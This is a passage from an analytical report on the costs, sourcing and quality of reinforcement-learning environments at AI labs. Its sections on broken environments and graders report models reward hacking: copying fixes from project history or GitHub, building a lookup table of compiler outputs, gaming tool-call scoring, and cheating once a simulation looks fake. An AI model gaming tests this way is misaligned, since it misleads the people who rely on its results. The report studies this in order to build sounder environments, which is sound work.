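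### A lower estimate

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the computing for a hard software engineering task costs roughly $10 to $1,000. He assumed 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task at $0.10 to $1 each, and suggested that labs could reasonably spend the same order of magnitude on the environment itself.

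Mechanize's total of 320 rollouts (64 for each of five uses) is well within Greenblatt's range. The two estimates differ on the cost per rollout, which is $7.50 in Mechanize's forecast and at most $1 in Greenblatt's estimate.

Greenblatt later explained that his figure was lower because he expected labs to train on many smaller tasks, and to use fewer tokens on most of them than Mechanize assumed. He also pointed out that retail prices include a markup over what companies pay for computing, which could easily account for a factor of three. A third of $2,400 is $800, which is within his range. He accepted that the gap is much smaller for the hardest tasks, where a single attempt can use millions of tokens.

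Reflection's training run offers a rough test. It used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, or some 7 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $21 million, or about 21 cents for each of its 100 million rollouts. Reflection trained on nearly a million tasks, so the average task received about 100 rollouts and used a little over $20 of computing.

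This is close to the bottom of Greenblatt's range and far below Mechanize's forecast. One run isn't conclusive, because a frontier lab may train a larger model on longer tasks and reuse each task several times. But even if a frontier lab's rollouts cost ten times as much as Reflection's, each would still cost well under $7.50.

The run also suggests that labs can't be paying vendor prices for everything they train on. A million tasks at $200 each, the low end of the usual range, would cost $200 million, almost ten times the estimated computing bill. Reflection also used open-source tasks and tasks it made itself, so it presumably got most of the tasks for much less.

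Greenblatt thought Mechanize had overstated average spending per environment by perhaps ten times or more, but he found it more plausible that labs would pay such prices for some high-quality environments. He expected labs to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on computing for reinforcement learning, because they can buy more computing from an established industry but can't buy more good environments as quickly.

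The interview evidence fits Greenblatt's view of the average better. In early 2026, about halfway through Mechanize's forecast period, people were still quoting $200 to $2,000 for tasks bought from vendors. Adding the cheap and free tasks that labs also use would lower the average further. But labs occasionally pay $20,000 for a task, which is more than Mechanize predicted.

### What $1 billion would buy

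In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion that year and Anthropic around $6 billion. He thought it wouldn't be crazy for such companies to spend 5% of that on environments, which would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic. His guess for Anthropic's total spending was low. Reuters reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion, 5% of which would be about $630 million.

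Greenblatt uses "environment" for a setting together with its task, so his prices are comparable with the task prices from the interviews. The table combines the two:

| Price of each task | Number that $1 billion buys | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | Greenblatt: about an hour of a decent software engineer's time |
| $200 | 5 million | Bottom of the range in the interviews |
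| $1,000 | 1 million | Greenblatt |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | Top of the usual range in the interviews |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | Greenblatt |

DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $1,000 per task, a set of that size would cost about $25 million, so $1 billion would buy about 40 such sets. Even at $10,000 per task, it would buy about four.

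A low-priced task can depend on much more than an hour of work, because developers can reuse the same work across many similar tasks. Greenblatt expected them to make environments in batches this way. A team might spend $100,000 building a simulated accounting system and then vary the invoices, errors and deadlines to get 1,000 tasks at $100 each. The lab gets much better engineering than $100 would normally buy, but Erdil and colleagues warn that generating tasks this way reduces their variety and how much the model can learn from them. A thousand versions of one invoice problem are probably worth much less to the lab than a thousand unrelated accounting problems.

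For the same reason, the number of tasks a lab could buy with $1 billion is a poor guide to how many skills those tasks could cover. Vendors would also struggle to deliver millions of good tasks in a year, since the founders Barber and Denain interviewed had trouble checking quality as their companies grew.

### Environments as a share of computing costs

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to compare the discussed $1 billion with what the company spent on computing over roughly the same period. Tom's Hardware gives compute and infrastructure costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) has the same amounts. Together with the $7.33 billion that Reuters reported for the whole of 2025, they give the total for July 2025 to June 2026:

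| Period | Calculation | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | $7.33 billion − $2.33 billion | $5.00 billion |
| January to June 2026 | | $8.95 billion |
| **July 2025 to June 2026** | **$5.00 billion + $8.95 billion** | **$13.95 billion** |

An environment budget of $1 billion would be equal to about 7% of that total (1 ÷ 13.95 = 7.2%).

The calculation combines two versions of the prospectus, because Reuters took the full-year figure from a confidential draft. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that gives $7.3 billion from a later draft, so the number doesn't seem to have changed much. The dates also don't match exactly, because the year Anthropic was discussing in September 2025 would have run until about September 2026. Computing costs were rising quickly, so the share for that year was probably below 7%.

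However, much of Anthropic's computing bill goes to running Claude for customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Those amounts are about 52% and 66% of the computing totals for those periods. If the share for the second half of 2025 was between those two, Anthropic spent roughly $8.5–9.2 billion on this work from July 2025 to June 2026. The discussed $1 billion would be 11–12% of that.

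OpenAI's figures give a similar result. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the amount for 2025. Its reported $1 billion data budget for 2025 was therefore a little over 10% of that year's research computing, although the budget included human experts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the company's total research and development spending in 2025 at $19.18 billion, of which $1 billion is about 5%. (It is a coincidence that the two totals are both around $19 billion.)

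OpenAI's computing plans have grown since that projection. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the company planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. A data budget still at $1 billion would be about 3% of the 2026 amount. The data budget may well have risen too, because a lab that trains for longer needs more tasks that its models haven't already mastered.

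Between July 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic spent an average of $1 billion on computing about every 26 days. Several hundred extra tasks, even at $2,000 each, would cost a frontier lab less than $2 million, which is very small compared with that spending.

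## What do labs build in-house, and how much can models build for them?

Labs can have their staff build environments and their models generate tasks in bulk, instead of buying every task they train on. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently done "substantially more in-housing" as they built up their own data teams. This is one person's impression, but a founder who sells to labs has little reason to exaggerate a trend that takes business from startups.

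### In-house teams

Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling*, online in May 2026, gives some idea of how a lab organises this work. The engineer joins a team that builds environments for new kinds of work, and chooses valuable tasks, designs the rewards, looks for ways a model could cheat and measures whether training on the environment helped. The engineer also manages outside data vendors and judges what they deliver. Anthropic's own staff may therefore contribute a good deal to the environments it buys, since they might choose the skill and design the grader before a vendor's contractors write any tasks.

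Anthropic's January 2026 listing for *Research Engineer, Universes* is for a more ambitious team, which builds long, very realistic tasks far beyond what current models can do, with ambiguous goals and interruptions. The company's *Software Engineer, RL Data* covers the supporting infrastructure, such as data pipelines and the sandboxes where tasks run. Office work has a separate role, *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, because Anthropic believes that much of it requires training on organisations' real data and workflows. A cybersecurity opening, *Research Engineer*, is on the team that leads Anthropic's reinforcement-learning research. Another Anthropic job involves teaching Claude to write fast code for accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models.

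These advertisements are good evidence that Anthropic is investing in its own environments in several fields, but much weaker evidence of what it has built, because they don't give the size of the teams or the number of environments. Barber and Denain also mention job postings by xAI, so Anthropic isn't the only frontier lab hiring for this work.

### Why labs build their own

Barber and Denain report that labs build in-house partly to avoid paying a vendor's margin, but the saving may be modest. Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so about $670 of the price of a $1,000 task would cover the direct cost of the work. A lab that hired the same experts itself could save at most $330, and it would have to recruit and supervise them and check their work. A lab couldn't save Micro1's much higher margin on off-the-shelf data by building the same data itself, because it would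 bear the whole cost alone.

In-house staff are also expensive. Anthropic advertised the Environment Scaling job at $350,000–$850,000 a year. The midpoint, $600,000, would buy 300 vendor tasks at $2,000 each or 3,000 at $200. So these engineers presumably spend most of their time on work that affects thousands of tasks at once, such as designing graders and generation pipelines, rather than writing tasks one at a time.

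Secrecy is probably a stronger reason. A vendor that receives an order for 500 tasks on a particular skill learns what the lab is working on. Even under an exclusive contract, the vendor's staff know what the lab ordered, and a breach like the one at Mercor could expose it.

Labs also have more expertise than vendors in a few areas, most obviously AI research. A vendor that wanted tasks about speeding up a training run would need people who had done it, many of whom work at labs. A lab engineer who has made a program run faster on an accelerator could turn that work into a task, with the measured speed as the reward.

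### Records of real use

A company with a popular agent can also learn from what its customers ask for. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its own models, called Composer, to run the agent. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on coding tasks in environments that copy real Cursor sessions as closely as possible. The model uses the same tools in training as it does for customers, and the mix of tasks reflects the most common uses of the product. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so it needs a large supply of prompts.

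Cursor also drew on real sessions for an internal evaluation suite, CursorBench, because it had found that public benchmark scores often bore only a loose relation to how useful a model was. The tasks come from its own engineers' work with agents:

| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Median lines of code changed | 181 | 7–10 |
| Median length of task description | 390 characters | 1,185–3,055 characters |

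In one CursorBench task, the agent gets a short complaint that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded. It has to find the cause using the code and the server logs, which contain misleading warnings. Cursor still publishes results on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual.

Cursor has trained directly on customers' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer an agent works on is much easier to simulate than the person giving it instructions. Cursor therefore releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

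The gains in a test on Composer 1.5 were fairly small. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Training with real users didn't prevent reward hacking either. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

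These records now belong to SpaceX, a much larger developer, which had acquired Cursor's maker, Anysphere, according to The Decoder's June 2026 report *Cursor announces its own AI model*. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a significantly larger model with SpaceXAI, using the two companies' combined data.

Usage records contain only what people already ask an agent to do. If nobody uses Cursor to plan a laboratory experiment, Cursor won't get any tasks of that kind from its customers.

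### Partnerships with software companies

Partnerships might fill some of these gaps. Barber and Denain mention OpenAI's health integrations alongside the deals with Benchling, Shopify and Stripe, but that any of these partnerships contribute to training is only an inference. The deals could just let customers use a product through an assistant.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, provides firmer evidence. The company says it encourages employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their normal work and, if they wish, send back records of what happened. It then builds imitations of common office applications and more specialised business systems, which accept the same inputs, return the same kinds of output and impose the same restrictions as the real ones. It also collects cases where the model failed for employees and recreates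 the circumstances so that the model can practise on them.

### Generating tasks automatically

Models can also make tasks without any record of real use. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, built a pipeline that produces command-line tasks with no human task writers. Suppose it is making a task about counting failed logins in a server log:

1. The pipeline picks a category, a difficulty and a scenario at random, and asks a language model for a matching task. The model writes the request ("count the failed logins for each user and save the totals in this file") and a hidden answer sheet with the exact file contents and the correct totals.
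2. The model writes a recipe for the container and tests of its starting state, for example that the log exists. The pipeline builds the container and runs these tests. If they fail, the model sees the errors and gets up to three rounds to correct the recipe. The pipeline discards the task if it still doesn't work.
3. Using the answer sheet, the model writes the grader, which checks that the output file exists and contains the right totals. The pipeline confirms that these tests fail before anyone has attempted the task.
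4. OpenAI's model o3 attempts the task 16 times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

The last step removed about half the candidates and left 3,255 tasks, most of them about files, logs and data processing. That implies roughly 6,500 candidates and over 100,000 attempts by o3. At an assumed 10 cents each, the attempts would have cost about $10,000, or a little over $3 per finished task. At $200–$2,000 per task, a vendor would charge $650,000 to $6.5 million for the same number, although its tasks should be much better.

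Gandhi and colleagues then trained three small open models with PPO. Two of the models needed only four GPUs for about two days. The table shows their pass rates before and after training:

| Model | Held-out generated tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned on other agents' transcripts | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

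The models improved much more on tasks from the same pipeline than on tasks that people had written. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the best result there was an increase from about one solved task to about six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8% on it, with a better agent program and many more turns. The best of the three small models often got stuck repeating the same commands and never solved a task in mathematics, machine learning or model training. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the pipeline may not have covered those fields well enough.

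The check by o3 also limits how hard the tasks can be. The pipeline discards any task that o3 fails in all 16 attempts, even if the task is sound. o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks on every attempt. The tasks were useful for models this small, but a frontier model in late 2026 would probably pass nearly all of them on every rollout and so learn almost nothing. Gandhi and colleagues add that the tasks resemble competition problems more than the vague requests people usually make.

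### Generation at larger developers

DeepSeek was already using agents to build environments for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). One agent turned reports and fixes from GitHub into working coding environments. Another made 1,827 environments for more general tasks. It wrote the tools, tasks and solutions, and added tools when the existing ones weren't enough to solve a task.

The system behind *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is much more elaborate. For a coding task, one agent checks that a project will run in a container and that software can test the result. It chooses a starting point from the project's history or a recorded session with a user, and designs a difficult change. A second agent builds the environment, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task, and an inspector checks the environment and their attempts for errors, mismatches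 between the instructions and the tests, and opportunities to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

These checks catch problems that the *Endless Terminals* filter would miss. A successful attempt by o3 doesn't prove that a task is sound, because o3 might have cheated or guessed a requirement that the instructions left out. DeepSeek's inspector examines how the agents got their results. DeepSeek also rechecks each task whenever a new training run uses it, and trains its model to build better tasks by rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and correct.

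DeepSeek left its training algorithms essentially unchanged for this model and credits nearly all the gains at this stage of training to better generated data and environments. However, it also scaled up the computing for reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the gains. The resulting model performs about as well as the leading closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, but falls behind much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. Its size may explain part of that gap, but one would also expect such a gap from a method that relies mainly on public code and everyday work.

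Cursor generates harder tasks because its model learns to solve most of the existing ones during training. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, as for Composer 2. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a codebase with many tests while keeping the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the original tests serve as the grader. Sometimes the deletion left clues. Composer once used a leftover cache file to work out what the missing function looked like, and another time it decompiled Java code to recover a programming interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents.

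Many other groups have built similar systems. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers several, including CLI-Gym, in which agents break a working computer setup so that other agents can learn to repair it.

Most of these systems make coding or command-line tasks, which software can test. Office work is more difficult, partly because a decision may depend on information spread over several documents. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations. Its planner starts from the finished product, such as a recommendation about which supplier of shipping cartons to use, and works backwards to the facts it requires. The system then finds or writes documents containing those facts. A test agent attempts the task and reports anything that prevents it from finishing. In the carton example, one supplier's freight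 charge was missing, so another model added it to the files without doing the price comparison.

Zeng and colleagues trained three models on a stronger model's transcripts of these tasks. One of them, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 879 to 1565 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional work scored with Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would beat the original in about 98% of comparisons. Much of the improvement depended on which model it imitated. Switching to a stronger model on the same tasks added 235 points, while better planning and repair of the tasks added 81. A frontier lab that already has one of the best models can't count on finding a much stronger one to imitate. To use such tasks for reinforcement learning, it would also need a reliable way to grade a supplier recommendation.

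### Can models build good environments alone?

In September 2025, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought that models would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves, with people only offering suggestions. He guessed that human engineers need a few days to create a good new class of environments, so he thought a model would need to succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours. He expected models to reach that level in perhaps three years and to give people substantial help before then.

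His expectation of substantial help has held up well. For coding tasks based on existing repositories, progress has been faster than his three-year estimate. Within a year, DeepSeek had agents doing nearly everything from choosing a project to repairing a faulty test. However, people at DeepSeek designed that pipeline, and the company describes its model's ability to construct tasks as "far from perfect".

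There is less evidence about entirely new classes of environment, the subject of Greenblatt's estimate. NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills* (2026) describes one example, in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, devised a visual counting environment from scratch and trained a small model on it. The model's accuracy on the task rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. That is impressive for an agent working without a human programmer, but counting answers are very easy to check, and NVIDIA had given the agent written guidance on how to work. Neither advantage would help much in building a convincing simulation of a company's finance department.

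Figures from Anthropic suggest that models are doing more of the work inside labs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. The figure covers all research and development, so the share for building environments could be higher or lower.

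Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that simulation can't provide the practice a model needs for most jobs, however capable the model that builds it. One reason Reed gives is that a model can't reliably grade a skill it doesn't yet understand. Even in coding, Reed points out, the maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also thinks some of the necessary information doesn't exist in advance, such as what customers will want from a new product they haven't yet had a chance to buy.

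Cursor's difficulty in simulating its users supports part of this argument. The gains in *WorkFactory* are weak evidence against it, because they are benchmark scores, which Reed distrusts. But labs don't have to rely on simulation alone. Reed concludes that the missing data will come from using models in the real economy, and Cursor and DeepSeek are already collecting some of it. The objection is more serious for a lab that wants to train a skill before it has customers who use that skill.

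### What labs keep private

No frontier lab publishes what share of its training tasks it bought, built or generated. Reflection has listed its sources and DeepSeek occasionally reports how many environments it used, but that isn't enough to work out what a company like Anthropic or OpenAI does.

The categories also overlap. A lab engineer might design a grader, pay a vendor for 200 expert-written examples and have a model turn them into 20,000 variations. Those tasks could count as in-house, bought or generated.

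Even an agreed count would be a poor guide to which tasks mattered most. Suppose a lab generated 950,000 coding tasks and bought 5,000 written by accountants. The purchased tasks would be about 0.5% of the total, but the model's progress in accounting might depend almost entirely on them.

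## How well do commercial environments train models?

A lab could spend $1 billion on environments and still lack a substitute for a public suite. The model might learn little because the tasks are faulty, or it might improve only at very similar tasks. Faults are common and well documented. The evidence on whether training carries over to other work is more encouraging, but most of it comes from companies that sell the tasks.

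### Broken environments

Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, warns vendors that broken environments make models worse and can ruin a whole training run (*How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space, June 2026). The model produces its own training data by acting in the environment, so one bug can spoil every rollout that runs into it.

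If a simulated customer database for training a sales agent sometimes returns records that are several minutes old, the agent can make a sensible decision from an old record, get a low score, and gradually learn to avoid the correct procedure. A support agent rewarded when a ticket's status changes to "resolved" can learn to close tickets without solving the customers' problems. Auriel W recommends repairing an environment before training if it causes more than 5% of rollouts to fail. The advice comes from reading thousands of transcripts, but Auriel W gives no figures for how much harm these bugs did.

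Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that repairing a faulty environment, and making the surrounding agent program more forgiving, raised an open model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor and the developers of the training software SkyRL were preparing to train the model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on tasks in law, banking and consulting. They first ran it untrained and studied its transcripts, which showed that the PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it had worked, the PDF reader scrambled tables, and some Python packages were missing. Mercor estimates that one pass of training on the unrepaired version would have added about as much to the score as the repairs did. A lab that trained on that version could have spent much of its computing on teaching the model to get around a broken PowerPoint tool.

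The buggy website copies that a researcher described to Barber and Denain presumably cause similar trouble. Even a copy that works may look fake. Auriel's *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* describes models that notice details such as nonsense email addresses and then cheat or make little effort. This is one practitioner's observation, but it suggests that cheap simulations have drawbacks that testing the software wouldn't reveal.

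A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so one founder told Barber and Denain that a second person should first solve it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee wanted the tasks to range smoothly in difficulty.

All this checking takes people, and a researcher at a newer lab told Barber and Denain that it was difficult to find anyone to oversee the contractors, who have to be kept motivated and might have a language model write their tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive Brendan Foody describes one way to check a grader. Mercor runs the customer's model ten times on a task, scores the results against the rubric, and has software and human reviewers judge whether the scores match the quality of the work. This is slow for something like a slide deck, because the rubric has to cover many different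 good decks and many kinds of mistake.

Faults still get through. The original version of Mercor's own benchmark rewarded noncommittal answers, so a model could have raised its score by learning to hedge. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark no longer rewards such answers.

### Finding the fix in later commits

Interviewees told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking mattered more than any other quality in an environment. In a standard example, an agent copies the fix from the project's own history. For the leap-year bug in the date library, the builder sets the code back to the commit, or saved version, before the repair. If the copy in the sandbox still contains the project's full history, the agent can list the later commits, find the maintainer's repair for 29 February and copy it, which passes every test.

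While training a model at the company General Reasoning, Zarov, Course and colleagues (*Avalon-M1*, 2026) found this fault in SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, two open collections of coding tasks. SWE-smith's builders had added each bug as an uncommitted change, so a single command restored the correct code. In another collection, MiMo, about a fifth of the tasks (519 of 2,698) had the finished implementation on another branch of the same repository.

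General Reasoning rebuilt the repositories so that agents could no longer reach anything later than the starting commit. But in one check after the repair, agents in 24 of 66 OpenSWE sessions downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Many environments have to download other software, so General Reasoning couldn't always cut off the internet entirely. Instead, it put a filter outside the sandbox, where the agent couldn't alter it. The filter allows or blocks particular addresses and becomes stricter just before the agent's first command. It also has to block some ordinary package sites, because they host a later release of the same project that contains the fix.

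Another agent cheated at writing a C compiler. It could see the test programs, so it ran gcc, an existing compiler in the sandbox, on them and stored the correct outputs in a table. The environment already guarded against this by testing the compiler on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing. The agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Zarov and colleagues altered the programs more deeply, which made the table fail on 98.6% of them, but they think the complete solution is to generate new programs for every test.

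General Reasoning made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories during the run, which used 147 environments. The commonest faults were:

| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| The model could see the reference answer, the rubric or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Crashes, stalls and similar failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| One constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
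| The model could recover the solution from files, project history or the internet | 14 |

An environment can appear in more than one row. The company had audited the environments before it started, but it first found many types of fault in the rollouts. A buyer is therefore likely to discover some defects in an environment only after paying for it and starting to train on it.

### How often do graders reward wrong work?

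Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write changes that would pass the tests for open coding tasks without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on about 58% when shown part of the correct fix and 32% without it. A grader that seems adequate today may therefore be too weak for later, stronger models.

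Those figures come from deliberate attacks. Rajan examined 873 successful transcripts that SWE-smith's developers had used to train a model, to see what training had rewarded. In 19.4% of them, the submitted code behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of the differences were harmless, and a reviewing model classified 6.9% of the transcripts as wrong fixes. The corresponding rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym, another open collection, and 2.3% in a sample from a set released by NVIDIA. One of the wrong fixes made an exception for the exact input that the test used.

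If a few per cent of rewards are wrong, a model's skill may not suffer much. Rajan cites an experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed scores on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. But wrong rewards may also make the model's behaviour worse. Zarov and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage.

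Rajan audited only open data, because outsiders can't inspect the environments that labs buy privately. Public suites have the same weaknesses. SWE-bench Pro V2 still had exploitable graders in 23 of 100 sampled tasks after its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on repairs. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had them in only 2 of 62. A lab could probably match the soundness of SWE-bench Pro V2 with ordinary purchased tasks, but matching Terminal-Bench would take unusually careful work.

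### The Corecraft study

Surge, which sells environments, has published the most detailed account of what a model learned from one. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie et al., 2026) describes a fictional online shop for computer parts, where the agent works in customer support. The simulation holds more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders, products and warranty policies, and gives the agent 23 tools for searching and changing them. It is deliberately messy: some records are incomplete, for instance, and a search returns at most ten results without a warning that there are more.

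In a typical task, a customer has ordered a motherboard and a case that is too small for it. The agent has to find the order, notice the mismatch, recommend a replacement and work out the new price. Experts wrote a rubric of specific criteria for each task, and a judging model checks the agent's final response against it. The reward is the share of criteria met, so a response that meets six of eight earns 0.75. A task counts as passed only if the response meets every criterion.

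Mehta and colleagues split the tasks at random into 1,000 for training and 150 held-out tasks. They started with GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, and trained it for one pass through the 1,000 tasks using a variant of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per task. They then tested it on the held-out tasks and on benchmarks from other developers:

| Test | What the model has to do | Before | After | Gain (points) |
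|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | New requests at the same simulated shop | 25.37% | 36.76% | +11.39 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Handle customer-service conversations for a retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% | +7.4 |
| Toolathlon | Complete long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% | +6.8 |
| BFCL Parallel | Call several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | +4.5 |
| BFCL Simple | Call one software function | 91.5% | 93.5% | +2.0 |

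The held-out result is the weakest evidence of general skill. The held-out tasks have the same shop, tools and style of rubric as the training tasks, so a model that had learned only Corecraft's routines, or what the judging model scored highly, would improve on them too. τ²-Bench Retail is also about customer service in a shop.

Toolathlon is a better test, because its 108 tasks include managing servers and grading coursework, and it scores agents by checking what they did. Mehta and colleagues ran it three times. The number of tasks the model solved on every run rose from 10 to 19, so the model had become more reliable as well as more successful. The model also took more turns per task, about 33 compared with 28, which they interpret as more thorough checking.

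Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality, diversity and realism of the environment. Surge has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the experiment doesn't test it. Testing it would require training the same model on 1,000 tasks from a simpler or machine-generated environment and comparing the results, and they list such comparisons as future work. They also trained only one base model, for a single pass, and report repeated runs only for Toolathlon. The improvement is probably real, but any 1,000 reasonable tool-use tasks might have produced it.

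*Rufus-Air* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It trained a different model on about 2,000 tasks in an adapted version of AWM, a collection of synthetic environments. The model gained 9.8 points on τ²-Bench Retail, compared with 7.4 for the model trained on Corecraft, and 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, another test of tool use. This suggests that a lab could get similar gains without buying an expert-written simulation, but it doesn't prove that synthetic environments are better, because the two models had different starting points.

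### Other results from vendors

Models trained on Mercor's tasks have also improved on tasks outside the training set. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that training GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks nearly doubled its pass rate on Mercor's own benchmark, though from only 3.8%. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that used GLM 4.7 and almost 2,000 tasks.

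Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the resulting model on outside benchmarks. Its Toolathlon score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. On GDPval, where judges compare a model's work with a professional's, its share of wins and ties rose from 55.0% to 62.7% in a single run. The model also improved at medical questions, although it had trained only on law, consulting and finance. In one case, it chose the right types of medical test both before and after training, but included all the necessary details in its final answer only after training. This looks like a better working habit rather than new medical knowledge.

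The most relevant vendor result for public suites comes from another Surge experiment. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 private tasks. They wrote 1,000 of these in the format of SWE-bench and 700 in the style of Terminal-Bench, and checked that none overlapped with the benchmarks they would use for testing:

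| Public benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 4, a revision of version 3. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved 73 tasks, up from about 60, without training on any of them. A lab that had never used the benchmark's files could evidently have obtained much the same kind of skill from Surge. Surge collected its tasks before DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon came out, so it can't have written the tasks with those benchmarks in mind, but it did copy the formats of earlier public suites.

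Much of the improvement came from finishing work properly. Before training, the model's typical failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. Training made it better at covering every requirement and keeping existing features intact. The leading labs' models may already do this well and so gain less from the same tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen didn't train a second model on free coding tasks for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much advantage the expert-written tasks had over free ones.

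All these experiments are small by the standards of frontier labs. Foody told Sequoia's audience that a run on 1,800 tasks cost about $500,000 in computing, and that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At that rate, 1,800 tasks is about one day's purchases. The results show what a model gains from its first couple of thousand tasks of a given kind, and the next hundred thousand probably add much less per task.

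### Five environments and two small models

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer more systematically, using five existing research environments. The team was mainly from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan. In WebShop, an agent looks for products in a simulated online shop, and in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine. In TextCraft it makes items in a text version of Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a simple grid.

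Xi and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on one environment at a time. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per task, then tested each trained model on all five environments. The table shows the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, with scores on the training environment in bold:

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
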